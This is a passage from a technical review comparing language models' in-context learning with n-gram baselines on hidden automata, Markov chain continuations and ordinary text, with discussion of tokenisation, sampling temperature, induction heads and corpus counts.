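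With only 29 outputs in the prompt, the 6-gram model got 97.3% of the easier cases right and 60.7% of the harder ones, where its limit with unlimited data is 83%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 93.5% and 43.8% when it reasoned in words about a version of the task that described the structure.

Gupta and colleagues read 60 of Claude's answers, half of them correct. In about 70% of them, Claude worked out that *a* has no effect. In about half, it worked out that *b* and *c* turn a 1 into a 0. It looked more often for patterns that repeat every two steps than for patterns that repeat every three, although the prompt said there were three states. None of its 1,000 answers mentioned sums or remainders. Claude's reasoning looks like trigram counting written out in words, and it fails in the same places as trigram counting.

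### Telling the models about the automaton

Gupta and colleagues also tested some models with prompts that explain the source. In one prompt, they describe a three-state automaton and ask for step-by-step reasoning. In another, they present the same structure as a house with three rooms, where portals a, b and c lead from room to room and the walls are red or green.

| Prompt | GPT-5, output task | o3-mini, output task | Claude 3.5, output task | GPT-5, completion task |
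|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, immediate answer | 83.6 | 72.8 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| Basic, reasoning first | 83.6 | 74.7 | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Automaton described | 96.7 | 86.1 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Rooms and portals | 96.6 | 92.4 | 82.9 | 87.5 |

On the output task, GPT-5 went from well below the trigram model to the level of the exhaustive search. The examples in the prompt were no more informative than before, so they had already contained enough information, and GPT-5 was able to use it. It had scored lower before because its assumptions about where the sequence came from were not good enough.

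Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, make the same distinction for a different test. Their prompt gives examples of a hidden program's behaviour and says that one fixed program produced them, but doesn't describe the programming language. A gap from the optimal prediction therefore combines the effects of how well the model updates on evidence and its starting assumptions about "a fixed program". Ozelim and Zenil call a test that discloses the generator a "distinct, necessary control". GPT-5's result on the output task is a small example of such a control and suggests that most of its deficit there came from its starting assumptions.

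The n-gram models also had no information about three-state automata, and they still beat GPT-5 under the basic prompts. The explanation therefore doesn't invalidate the result, but it does change what the comparison measures. When the prompt describes the automaton, the natural comparison is with the exhaustive search, which also uses that description. GPT-5 matches the exhaustive search on the output task.

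On the completion task, GPT-5's best score was 87.5%, which it reached when the prompt described rooms and portals. This is below the 4-gram model and far below the 100% of the exhaustive search. When the prompt described the automaton, GPT-5 scored only 66.0%, though the two prompts convey essentially the same structure. One possible reason is that the room version makes the goal clearer, since it says that the path has to end in a green room. The basic prompt's phrase "follows the grammar" might suggest that every step of the string has to look legal.

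### Prompts, samples and missing answers

The main table reports each model's better score from the two basic prompts. Choosing the better score afterwards favours the language models, so it can't explain why they lost. However, only the proprietary models had two attempts. The open models answered immediately in every test, and some might have done better on the completion task with reasoning. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of prompts can capture everything a model might do. GPT-5's score differed by 21 points between two descriptions of the same structure, which makes this limitation more serious than they suggest.

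The open models were tested on 1,000 automata, while GPT-4o, Claude, o3-mini and GPT-5 were mostly tested on 30 because of the cost, which came to about $920 for GPT-5 alone. On the completion task, the 95% confidence intervals are 71.6% to 84.0% for GPT-5 and 77.5% to 87.5% for Claude. These results can't establish which of the two was better, or that Claude was worse than the bigram model.

They are enough to put both below the 4-gram model. Gupta and colleagues compared predictors on the same automata, which removes much of the noise caused by some automata being harder than others. The differences between the language models and the 4-, 5- and 6-gram models were all statistically significant.

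The scores also leave out answers that the program couldn't read. A model with 25 correct answers, one wrong answer and four unreadable ones scores 25 out of 26. This again favours the language models, but it barely affects the best scores. Claude's 82.8% on the completion task comes from a prompt with 0.1% unreadable answers, and GPT-5 had none with either basic prompt. When Gupta and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, GPT-4o dropped eight places on the completion task, but the other models stayed in the same order.

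### A baseline that already knows the format

A more serious objection is that a programmer gave the n-gram model its rules, which are that recent tokens matter most, longer matches are better, and the answer is whatever followed the match. A language model has to infer these rules from a short instruction. For the output task, the basic prompt instructs it only to act as a sequence completion model and output the next element.

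Gupta and colleagues reply in a footnote that they believe all the models are "sophisticated enough to accomplish this without issue". They are mostly right about the output task. Unreadable answers to the basic prompts never exceeded 2%, and most models scored far above a constant guess, so they understood what sort of answer to give.

It is less convincing for the completion task. With the basic prompt, which asked for an immediate answer, 99.7% of Claude's responses and 80.2% of o3-mini's were unreadable. Both models gave readable answers when the prompt asked for reasoning and an answer in tags, but "without issue" is too strong. The baseline for this task also has more built-in knowledge of the task. Because acceptance depends on the final state, it considers only places where an example has one to five symbols left, and it always copies through to the end of the string.

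Even a model that recognises that the next element is a 0 or a 1 may treat the sequence as noisy or look for a repeating pattern. The baseline's programmer had ruled out both possibilities.

Gupta and colleagues give two further reasons why transformers should be able to match the baseline. One is the proof that transformers can represent n-gram models, but it concerns probabilities stored in the weights. The other is that transformers beat n-gram models on RegBench, but those transformers had trained on thousands of RegBench languages. Both arguments are about what the architecture can do after suitable training, so they give little reason to expect that a model trained on web text will start counting n-grams when it sees a string of a's, b's and c's.

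A fairer test could put several solved problems from other automata in the prompt before the real one. These would show the language model the format and could help it learn something about the source, but they might also give it an advantage over an n-gram counter that ignores them.

### Tokens and symbols

The n-gram models work with individual symbols, while a language model works with the tokens its tokeniser produces. In the completion task, the strings have no spaces, so a tokeniser may split caacb into ca and acb in one place and into caa and cb in another. An n-gram model still matches the two occurrences, but an attention head that compares tokens could miss the match.

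Gupta and colleagues tried to remove this problem by putting commas and spaces between the symbols. Every model they could score did worse. GPT-4o fell 5 points, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct fell 24, from 79.2% to 55.2%, which is almost the score of a random string.

This result is hard to interpret because the commas made the symbols easier to separate but also made the prompts longer and less like ordinary strings. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that separators which produce more tokens tend to lower accuracy when models retrieve values from long lists. In that study, the choice of separator also affected Llama 2 when the number of tokens stayed the same, so length can't be the whole reason. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in-context learning of artificial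 languages also depends on which tokens represent the symbols. The comma test therefore confirms that formatting has a large effect, but it doesn't show how well the models would have done with ideal tokens.

As a second check, Gupta and colleagues asked the models whether short strings matched a simple pattern, ab followed by one or more copies of abc. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 were right every time, so they could evidently read strings without spaces. But checking one string against a stated rule is much easier than finding the same few symbols at different positions in 30 strings, so the check doesn't rule out that tokenisation hurt the models on the real task.

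Split symbols are a poor explanation for the gap on the output task, because that prompt already has commas between the symbols. If each comma is its own token, the two symbols that a trigram model uses take up four tokens in the prompt, and the three that a 4-gram model uses take up six. Most non-reasoning models scored between the trigram and 4-gram baselines, or a little lower. That is more impressive when measured in the models' own tokens, because a baseline that counted those tokens, commas included, would need a larger n to do as well.

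### Whether in-context learning loses to simple learners

Gupta and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is "not competitive with even very primitive forms of learning". This is a fair summary for the models, prompts and prompt lengths they tested.

They go further and suggest that language models can't generalise to entirely new language problems. Their own results are evidence against this. Most of the models beat the trigram baseline on the output task, with automata that were not chosen for familiarity, and GPT-5 solved the task once it had a description of the source.

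Gupta and colleagues also tested longer prompts, increasing the number of examples from 30 to 600 for Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, one of the better small models. On the output task, the model overtook the 4-gram and 5-gram models and roughly caught up with the 6-gram. By then a 7-gram model was clearly better than the 6-gram, so the best n-gram model was still ahead. On the completion task, the language model improved while the n-gram models mostly did not, but it stayed below the 4-gram model. Gupta and colleagues see no reason to change their conclusion. However, a model that overtakes two of the three baselines above it when given more data differs from one that can't learn the task.

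Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, got much better results with small models on a related problem. They tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states. They gave no instructions, assigned a fixed token to each symbol, and considered only the probabilities of those tokens, which removes most doubts about format and tokenisation. As the sequences grew, up to 4,096 symbols, the models' predictions generally approached those of an optimal predictor given the true parameters.

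The two studies are compatible. A hidden Markov model is noisy, so even an optimal predictor makes many mistakes, and the sequences were up to 70 times as long as a prompt in the output task. Dai and colleagues also found that the models' predictions resembled those of several methods, including predictors that use only the last few symbols. The Baum–Welch algorithm, which was given the number of hidden states, did better than the language models on short sequences, before they caught up on longer ones. A prompt with 29 outputs may be too short for this kind of learning to work well.

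No one seems to have repeated the three-state tests with 2026 models. Ozelim and Zenil's August 2026 results are relevant because they cover 105 model configurations, including frontier systems. The best configuration answered 92% of queries correctly. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the optimal ones. Accuracy on the three-state tasks could therefore also improve while the probabilities remained poor, and comparing models with a voting baseline would not reveal this.

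*Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original problem. The models must identify a hidden automaton exactly, by querying whether particular strings are accepted and by proposing complete automata. The prompt explains the task, and the only symbols are a and b. With four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 85% of the time, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning never did. With eight or nine states, no model exceeded 25%, while classic algorithms always succeeded.

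In some of the failures, the model didn't choose useful questions. In others, a standard algorithm could have recovered the automaton from the answers the model had already collected, so the model failed to use information that was in the prompt. The n-gram baselines exposed the same kind of gap on a much easier task, since a model can predict most outputs correctly without identifying the whole automaton.

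None of these tests let the models run code. An agent that could run code and knew the source was a three-state automaton could write the exhaustive search itself. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to state whether this is allowed, because otherwise the results would measure programming as much as learning from the prompt.

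## Generating a continuation: language models against counts from the same prefix

The three-state tests required one output, or at most five symbols. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models continue random sequences and compared the results with continuations sampled from an in-context n-gram model. When the next symbol depended on the last eight, the n-gram model came closer to the true probabilities than any of the language models. The n-gram model had only the prefix, while the language models' prompts in that comparison also listed the true probabilities.

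### Sources, models and prompts

A program generates a prefix of 256 or 2,048 symbols from a Markov chain on A, B and C, in which the next symbol depends on the previous 1, 2, 4 or 8 symbols. The paper's "8-gram process" is an order-8 chain in the terms used so far. The table shows how often each context would occur in the prefix if all contexts were equally common.

| Order | Possible contexts | Average occurrences in 256 symbols | Average occurrences in 2,048 symbols |
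|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 85 | 682 |
| 2 | 9 | 28 | 227 |
| 4 | 81 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

At order 8, even the longer prefix would leave about 73% of the contexts unseen.

The study's four core configurations are GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two modes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Chat (which answers directly) and DeepSeek Reasoner (which reasons first). Wang and colleagues ran them in April 2026, so later models may do better.

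One prompt gives the model the prefix, with instructions to infer the order and transition pattern of the Markov process that produced it. The other also gives the order, the overall symbol probabilities and the transition table. A full table for order 8 contains 19,683 probabilities. Both prompts require a string of letters without spaces and rule out code in the answer. The lack of spaces may cause the same tokenisation problems as in the three-state completion task.

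### A baseline that replays the prefix

The n-gram model samples each new symbol in proportion to how often it followed the current context in the prefix. If that context does not occur in the prefix, the model backs off to shorter ones, then to overall symbol frequencies, then to a uniform distribution. It does no smoothing, so if the context does occur, any symbol that never followed it gets zero probability. These zeros could make the model's log loss infinite, but they do no harm here because the measures use only the generated symbols, not their probabilities.

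At order 8, this procedure mostly copies from the prefix. If the last eight symbols occurred once before, followed by C, the model outputs C. The new last eight symbols also occur at that place in the prefix, so the model outputs the symbol that came next there, and keeps copying in this way. It stops copying the passage only if the same eight symbols also occur elsewhere with a different continuation, or if it reaches the end of the prefix.

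The copied symbols are real draws from the source, so they fit the true probabilities about as well as fresh draws would. Wang and colleagues caution that the baseline does not recover the full transition table, but it doesn't need the full table to score well because it copies from the prefix. A language model could probably have scored about as well by repeating a long passage of the prefix.

### Two measures of a continuation

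The first measure, weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence (WJS), checks whether each context in the continuation has the right mixture of next symbols. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

WJS takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true probabilities after each context and the frequencies in the continuation, then averages it over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. Lower values are better. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so it stays finite even when a symbol never occurs.

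The second measure, context-conditioned likelihood gain (CCLG), asks how much better the true transition table explains the continuation than overall symbol frequencies do:

CCLG = average of [log q(symbol | context) − log q(symbol)]

Here q is the true source. A positive value means that the symbols tend to suit their contexts.

For example, suppose a two-symbol source switches symbol with probability 0.8 at every step, so each symbol has an overall probability of 0.5. A switch adds ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, to the CCLG total, and a repeat adds ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The table shows the scores for three long continuations.

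| Continuation | WJS | CCLG |
|---|---|---|
| Switches 80% of the time, like the source | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always switches | 0.075 | 0.47 |
| Fair coin flips | 0.051 | −0.22 |

The continuation that always switches has the highest CCLG, although it has none of the source's randomness. Its WJS is worse than that of coin flips. A higher CCLG is therefore better only up to the source's own value.

WJS has a different problem at order 8. If contexts are equally common, over 90% of those that appear in a 1,000-symbol continuation appear only once. After such a context, one symbol always has an observed frequency of 100%, even if the model sampled perfectly. With true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a perfect sampler averages a divergence of 0.22 on a single visit. Always writing the most probable symbol scores 0.12, and choosing uniformly at random scores 0.36. WJS still distinguishes a model that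 follows the table from one that ignores it, but it would rise from order 4 to order 8 even for a perfect sampler.

### Results by order

Wang and colleagues plot both measures but do not print the values, so the results here are comparisons rather than exact scores. With 2,048-symbol prefixes, the language models' CCLG was often positive at orders 1, 2 and 4. At order 8, CCLG fell sharply for most models, while WJS rose.

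The comparison with the n-gram model uses the prompts that include the transition table. On WJS, the n-gram model was competitive with or better than the language models at every order, and it had the best score at order 8. On CCLG, some language models beat it at low orders. At order 8, several of them lost this advantage and some fell below zero, while the n-gram model stayed comparatively stable.

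The language models' lead at low orders may not mean that they model the source better. At order 1, the n-gram model has dozens or hundreds of observations of every context, so its CCLG should be close to the source's own. A model that scores clearly higher is probably generating the most likely symbols too often, or reaching the most predictable contexts too often. Wang and colleagues also found that some models with a high CCLG still diverged from the true transition probabilities.

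The drop in CCLG at order 8 is harder to dismiss, since the measure doesn't need repeated visits to a context. If the rows of the table are independent, as in many of the earlier Markov experiments, a model that uses only shorter contexts would have a negative CCLG, as the coin flips do. The paper doesn't specify how the tables were drawn, so this explanation is plausible but not certain.

Neither the longer prefix nor the transition table consistently improved the continuations. Some model and prompt combinations produced fewer valid answers when the prompt included the table, so part of the difficulty may be the length of the prompt.

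### Why writing differs from predicting

In next-token prediction, the experimenter reads a model's probabilities after each symbol of a real sequence, so the model never has to choose a symbol or continue from its own choices. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested open models this way on sequences of up to 2,048 symbols. In a representative test with eight hidden states and eight symbols, Qwen2.5-7B predicted better than in-context n-gram models with n from 1 to 4. The difference from the order-8 result isn't all due to the method of testing, because a few recent symbols can carry most of the useful information in a hidden Markov model.

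*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied how errors build up in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. As the models wrote more text, the entropy of their next-token predictions rose, while their log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy and left the largest tuned models with too little.

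In a Markov chain, an improbable symbol need not cause later errors, because the transition table has a row for whatever context results, and both measures score the next symbol against that row. The risk of later errors is greater for a model that learns the table from the prompt, because its own output becomes part of the data it learns from.

Suppose a context occurred ten times in the prefix, followed by A six times and by B four times. An n-gram model that also counts its own output first gives A a probability of 0.6, but every A it generates in that context makes the next A more likely. Over a very long continuation, its estimate settles at a random value with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The baseline avoids this drift because it counts only the prefix.

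Sampling settings can change a continuation even if the model's probabilities are perfect. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) separates generation into two steps, one that transforms the predicted distribution and one that draws from the result. Temperature, a common transformation, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At T = 1 the distribution stays the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. At T = 0 the model always writes the most likely symbol, so in the example above, a model whose probabilities matched the source exactly would switch every time.

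DeepSeek Chat ran at temperature 0, so we can't tell from its continuations whether it could have sampled correctly. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at temperature 1 with low reasoning effort. Wang and colleagues chose these settings to "maximize output determinism", which makes sense for identifying a strategy but not for reproducing a random source. DeepSeek Reasoner used its default settings, and according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, temperature has no effect in that mode.

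Low temperatures can also make a model repeat itself in a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that had provided its training examples looped in 4%. The probability that the models assigned to repeating a passage also rose with each repetition.

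### Weak inference or weak sampling

A model may continue a sequence poorly because it failed to infer the transition probabilities, or because it inferred them but could not sample from them. The study tests inference separately, using games of rock-paper-scissors. Some players follow a fixed rule, such as copying the opponent's last move, and others choose at random with fixed probabilities. The prompt describes all the candidate strategies, and the language model has to identify both players' strategies from 100 to 1,000 rounds of play.

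A simple program that picks the most likely strategy was always right. Longer histories generally didn't help the language models and often made them do worse, so the models were failing to use evidence in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also tested next-move prediction with teacher forcing, which supplies the true history so that earlier mistakes don't affect later predictions. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

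| Model | Identified both players | Correct next move | Correct next move when it had identified the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 21% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 75% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23% | 54.2% | 70.0% |

The rules in this test are deterministic, so weak sampling can't explain the errors. DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini often failed to identify the strategies, and even when they had the right rule, they applied it wrongly about a third of the time. DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5 did much better, and some of their errors in free generation may come from failing to keep following a rule. But over 1,000 generated rounds, the stronger models' performance declined only slightly at first and then levelled off, so their errors don't seem to accumulate steadily.

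When the rules depended on the last two rounds, DeepSeek Reasoner still usually identified the players but followed the rules less strictly. Identifying a rule and carrying it out are therefore separate problems. Both differ from estimating thousands of probabilities, so we can't tell from these tests what went wrong at order 8.

Other work gives strong evidence that sampling is also a weakness. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. Across several distributions, its average total variation distance from the targets was 0.03 when it wrote the distributions out and 0.43 to 0.52 when it sampled from them. Base models sampled better than their instruction-tuned versions in all three families tested.

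Separate calls are a harder test than one continuation, because the model can't see its earlier choices. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tried both methods with 11 models, including GPT-5.2, and 15 distributions. When the models generated 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed a statistical test on one of the 15 distributions. When they generated each number in a separate call, ten of the models passed on none. Seeing earlier output evidently helps a model correct its frequencies, though it can also introduce patterns. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that long lists of supposedly random digits sometimes repeated every ten values.

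Weak sampling is a good explanation for low-order continuations that combine a high CCLG with the wrong transition frequencies, especially when the prompt gives the table. It is a poor explanation at order 8, because a model that found the right row but chose the most likely symbol too often would have a high CCLG, and several models had values near or below zero. A different sampling bias might lower CCLG, such as the tendency to avoid repeats that *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes, but more likely the models did not find or use the right row. That could be a failure of inference when the prompt gives only the prefix, but when it includes the table, it is a failure to look up eight symbols and apply the result.

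The n-gram model had another advantage, since a program drew its symbols with a random-number generator. A fairer comparison would use the same program to sample from the language model's next-symbol probabilities. For models whose probabilities aren't available, the prompt could supply a random number for each symbol. Gu and colleagues found that capable models can convert such numbers into draws from simple distributions quite accurately. If a model still did worse than the n-gram model at order 8, weak sampling would no longer be a likely reason.

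## Ordinary text: counts from the prompt and counts from a training corpus

With random sequences, nearly all the useful information about the source is in the prompt. Results on ordinary text are harder to interpret because a pretrained language model has also learned from its training corpus, while an in-context n-gram model uses only counts from the prompt. If the language model predicts a news article better, most of its advantage probably comes from pretraining rather than in-context learning.

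The n-gram model also has much less data for each context in ordinary text. A 1,000-token prompt from a three-symbol chain contains each pair of symbols about 110 times, while most pairs in an ordinary text prompt of that length occur only once.

### Where a passage repeats itself

This short passage contains a name, a repeated phrase and a variable name from a computer program:

> Marta Quell joined the harbour board in May. In June the harbour board asked Marta Quell to rename total_berths, because total_berths counted boats.

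Suppose each word and punctuation mark is a token, "in" and "In" are different tokens, and the tokeniser splits total_berths into "total", "_" and "berths". There are 29 tokens to predict after the first. In 21 cases the last token is new, so a bigram counter finds no match and falls back on overall frequencies. The table shows the other eight cases.

| Last token | What followed it before | What comes next |
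|---|---|---|
| the | harbour | harbour |
| harbour | board | board |
| board | in | asked |
| Marta | Quell | Quell |
| Quell | joined | to |
| total | _ | _ |
| _ | berths | berths |
| berths | comma | counted |

The counter is right five times, always within a repeated name, phrase or identifier. All three errors come just after the repetition ends, where the counter predicts that the old text will continue. A longer context doesn't help there. "The harbour board" appears once earlier, followed by "in", so a 4-gram model makes the same mistake.

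A corpus n-gram model has nearly the opposite strengths. It can't predict the surname Quell, but it has plenty of data on what follows "In June".

### n-gram heads in models of ordinary text

After their RegBench experiments, Akyürek and colleagues put the same n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters and trained them on 7 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a public text collection. They replaced the second and second-to-last layers of each model with a set of three heads each. Each set, with its feed-forward networks, had as many parameters as a standard transformer layer, so the models stayed about the same size. The table gives the models' perplexities on test text.

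| Model | Without n-gram heads | Heads matching one token only | Heads matching one, two and three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | – | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 16.55 | – | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 | 15.24 |

The transformer's improvement is equivalent to an average of 0.07 nats per token, but matches in the prompt can help with only some tokens. If the whole gain came from a tenth of all tokens, it would average 0.7 nats on each of those.

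The GLA results suggest that longer matches help. A model whose heads matched only one token got about a quarter of the improvement, even though it had just as many new layers, so the gain is unlikely to come simply from changing the architecture.

The transformer gained most, which is surprising because transformers were the best at developing such heads on RegBench. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that current models, particularly at this size, are not good at learning n-gram heads from ordinary text. Larger models with more training may learn them well enough that built-in heads would add little, but the experiment didn't test this.

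The transformer had clearly beaten RetNet and GLA on RegBench, but on ordinary text it started with the highest perplexity of the three. Skill at in-context counting is evidently a poor guide to overall loss on text, where knowledge in the weights matters much more.

These results don't isolate the value of counts, because the heads average the network's activations at the matching places, and an activation can carry information about meaning and grammar as well as a token's identity.

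### Exact and fuzzy matches

*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) introduces a predictor that searches the prompt for earlier passages resembling the current context and uses what came next. Exact matching requires identical tokens, while fuzzy matching uses a neural network to measure how similar two contexts are. The method improved next-token accuracy by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models.

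An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (2024), combines the prompt matches with a corpus n-gram model. How much the prompt matches help probably depends on what the corpus model already covers. If the corpus is small or unlike the test text, the prompt may be the only source of the right names and terms. If the corpus is large and similar to the test text, the corpus model already predicts many of the same tokens, and a misleading match in the prompt can make predictions worse overall.

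Fuzzy matching finds more matches in a prompt than exact matching does. For example, it could match "the port authority asked" with "the harbour board asked". But the similarity measure comes from training on other text, so fuzzy matching no longer tests what the prompt alone provides. If a language model beats exact matching but only equals fuzzy matching, its advantage over exact matching may come from having learned in training which phrases are alike.

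Some evidence suggests that large models also do more than exact matching. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) recorded the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open model, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin excluded "sinks", tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing to contribute. About half of the remaining attention went to tokens no more than 64 places back. Only 3.4% went to tokens that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token or of a similar internal state. Another 2.5% went to earlier occurrences of the current token or to the tokens just before them.

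The earlier occurrences are more useful than these small shares suggest. Oskin selected 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences and tested a rule that copies whatever followed the occurrence these heads attend to. The rule applied at between a tenth and a fifth of positions. It helped predict the model's top choice more than any rule that didn't use attention. The best rules for choosing an occurrence from the text alone helped a little over half as much.

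One text-only rule chose the earlier occurrence with the longest matching context, as a back-off model would, but it picked the same place as the heads only about half the time. The heads therefore seem to select among earlier occurrences using something other than match length. However, Oskin measured agreement with Mistral's predictions, not with the actual text of the novels, so the heads' choices weren't necessarily better.

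### What corpus counts can predict

Prompt counts measure how much of a prediction could come from repetition within one text, while corpus counts measure how much could come from the frequency of phrases in other text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds a corpus n-gram model with no upper limit on n. The model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and counts what follows it there. It shortens the context only when there is no match, and does no smoothing.

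Liu and colleagues tested the model on documents of up to 1,024 tokens, using counts from 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public training corpus. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the right token a probability above one half. The model got 47% of tokens right, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. The median n was 7, and accuracy was above 75% when n was at least 16.

The model was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College", but poor at predicting the first token of a name. Prompt counts have much the same pattern, as the Marta Quell passage shows. Both methods can therefore predict well-known names and phrases, and a correct prediction of "College" could come from either. They differ most on names that are new or rare in the corpus.

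Before testing, Liu and colleagues removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. Otherwise the model could have copied the next token from a duplicate of the test document. They also mixed the corpus model's probabilities with those of neural models, which reduced perplexity by up to 73%, so exact counts can evidently improve even neural models trained on huge amounts of text.

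The proof that transformers can represent n-gram models doesn't show that they learn them well from a corpus. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested this by training transformers on text from random n-gram models. Simple add-λ smoothing (the same method as add-α) outperformed the transformers when each context had its own arbitrary probabilities. But the transformers outperformed even methods designed for n-gram models when the contexts shared parameters. The Markov experiments showed a similar contrast between unrelated and related contexts within the prompt.

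### How closely language models follow corpus counts

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares transformers' predictions with rules based on counts from their training data. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. In the harbour passage, one rule would turn "asked Marta Quell" into "asked" followed by any two tokens. "To" is probably a common continuation of that pattern, although the exact phrase is unlikely to be in any corpus.

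For each prediction, Nguyen searched several hundred rules for the one whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule and the transformer had the same top prediction up to 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and up to 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

These percentages are high partly because the search uses the transformer's own prediction to choose the rule. On TinyStories, an ordinary back-off model using the same seven tokens agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time. Choosing the context length after the transformer's prediction was known raised this to 65.6%, and using the full set of rules raised it to 78.0% (the 79% figure uses a slightly different measure of closeness). Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but do not explain them, because the method does not determine in advance which rule will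 fit.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared more than 1,400 saved versions of language models with corpus n-gram models to see how the relationship changes during training. The models' word probabilities correlated best with unigram frequencies at first, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. A combination of word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

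The 98% comes from early in training, when the models relied heavily on word frequency. The fit then fell but stayed above 50% even for the largest models. The fit hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took the counts from a corpus that the models had not trained on. The correlation therefore seems to depend more on general patterns of English than on the details of one training set.

The choice of test words also meant that prompt counts could make little difference. Each word came from a single sentence, which removes nearly all the repetition that would occur in a longer text. The researchers excluded sentences with any capitalised word after the first, which removes most names.

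### Why agreement with corpus counts is not evidence of in-context learning

A corpus n-gram model uses the prompt only to decide which counts to look up. If its context is four tokens long, changing earlier tokens doesn't affect its prediction. A neural model could therefore match its predictions perfectly without learning anything from the rest of the prompt. Induction heads instead find patterns "over the context, rather than over the training data", as Olsson and colleagues put it.

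*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) illustrates the difference. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". A corpus bigram model would make the same prediction in both cases, so the increase must come from the earlier text.

Agreement with corpus counts doesn't rule out in-context learning either. One of Nguyen's examples is a story about a rhinoceros named Roxy, a name split into the tokens "R" and "oxy". After the first "R", the transformer's top prediction was "emy", as in Remy. When the next sentence began with "R", it correctly predicted "oxy". An in-context bigram counter would also have predicted "oxy", because that token had followed "R" in the previous sentence.

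But Nguyen's method also found a corpus rule for this prediction, based on what followed "oxy. R" in the training stories. That context occurred eight times, presumably in other stories about a Roxy. The transformer may therefore have copied the name from the prompt, even though the rule describes its prediction using training counts. Replacing Roxy throughout with a name that never occurs in the training data would help to separate the two explanations, because the prompt counter would work as before while the corpus rule would have no counts to use.

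A poor match with corpus counts is also weak evidence of in-context learning, since a model's predictions can differ from those counts because it uses grammar or facts stored in its weights. Nguyen says that studying training-data statistics leaves out in-context learning.

### Adapting a model by changing its corpus counts

A model can adapt to a new subject without changing its weights or learning in context. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) gives a transformer access to a large table of corpus counts. For each recent context, the table lists the most frequent next tokens and their back-off scores. The model combines its own vectors for these tokens, weighted by the scores, and adds the result to its input. An ordinary transformer would need 46–89% more training compute to reach the same loss on general text, even though it learns from the same corpus the counts come from.

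Because the table is separate from the weights, it can change after training. Magnusson and colleagues built new tables for mathematics, biomedicine and law, and tested them on a model with about a billion parameters. They gave the new table a weight of 0.25 and the original a weight of 0.75:

new score = 0.75 × general score + 0.25 × subject score

Loss on the relevant tasks fell for all three subjects. Accuracy rose on average for mathematics and law, but results for biomedicine were mixed. The improvements were small, comparable to the original table's improvement of 0.010 bits per byte over an ordinary transformer on a broad set of tasks.

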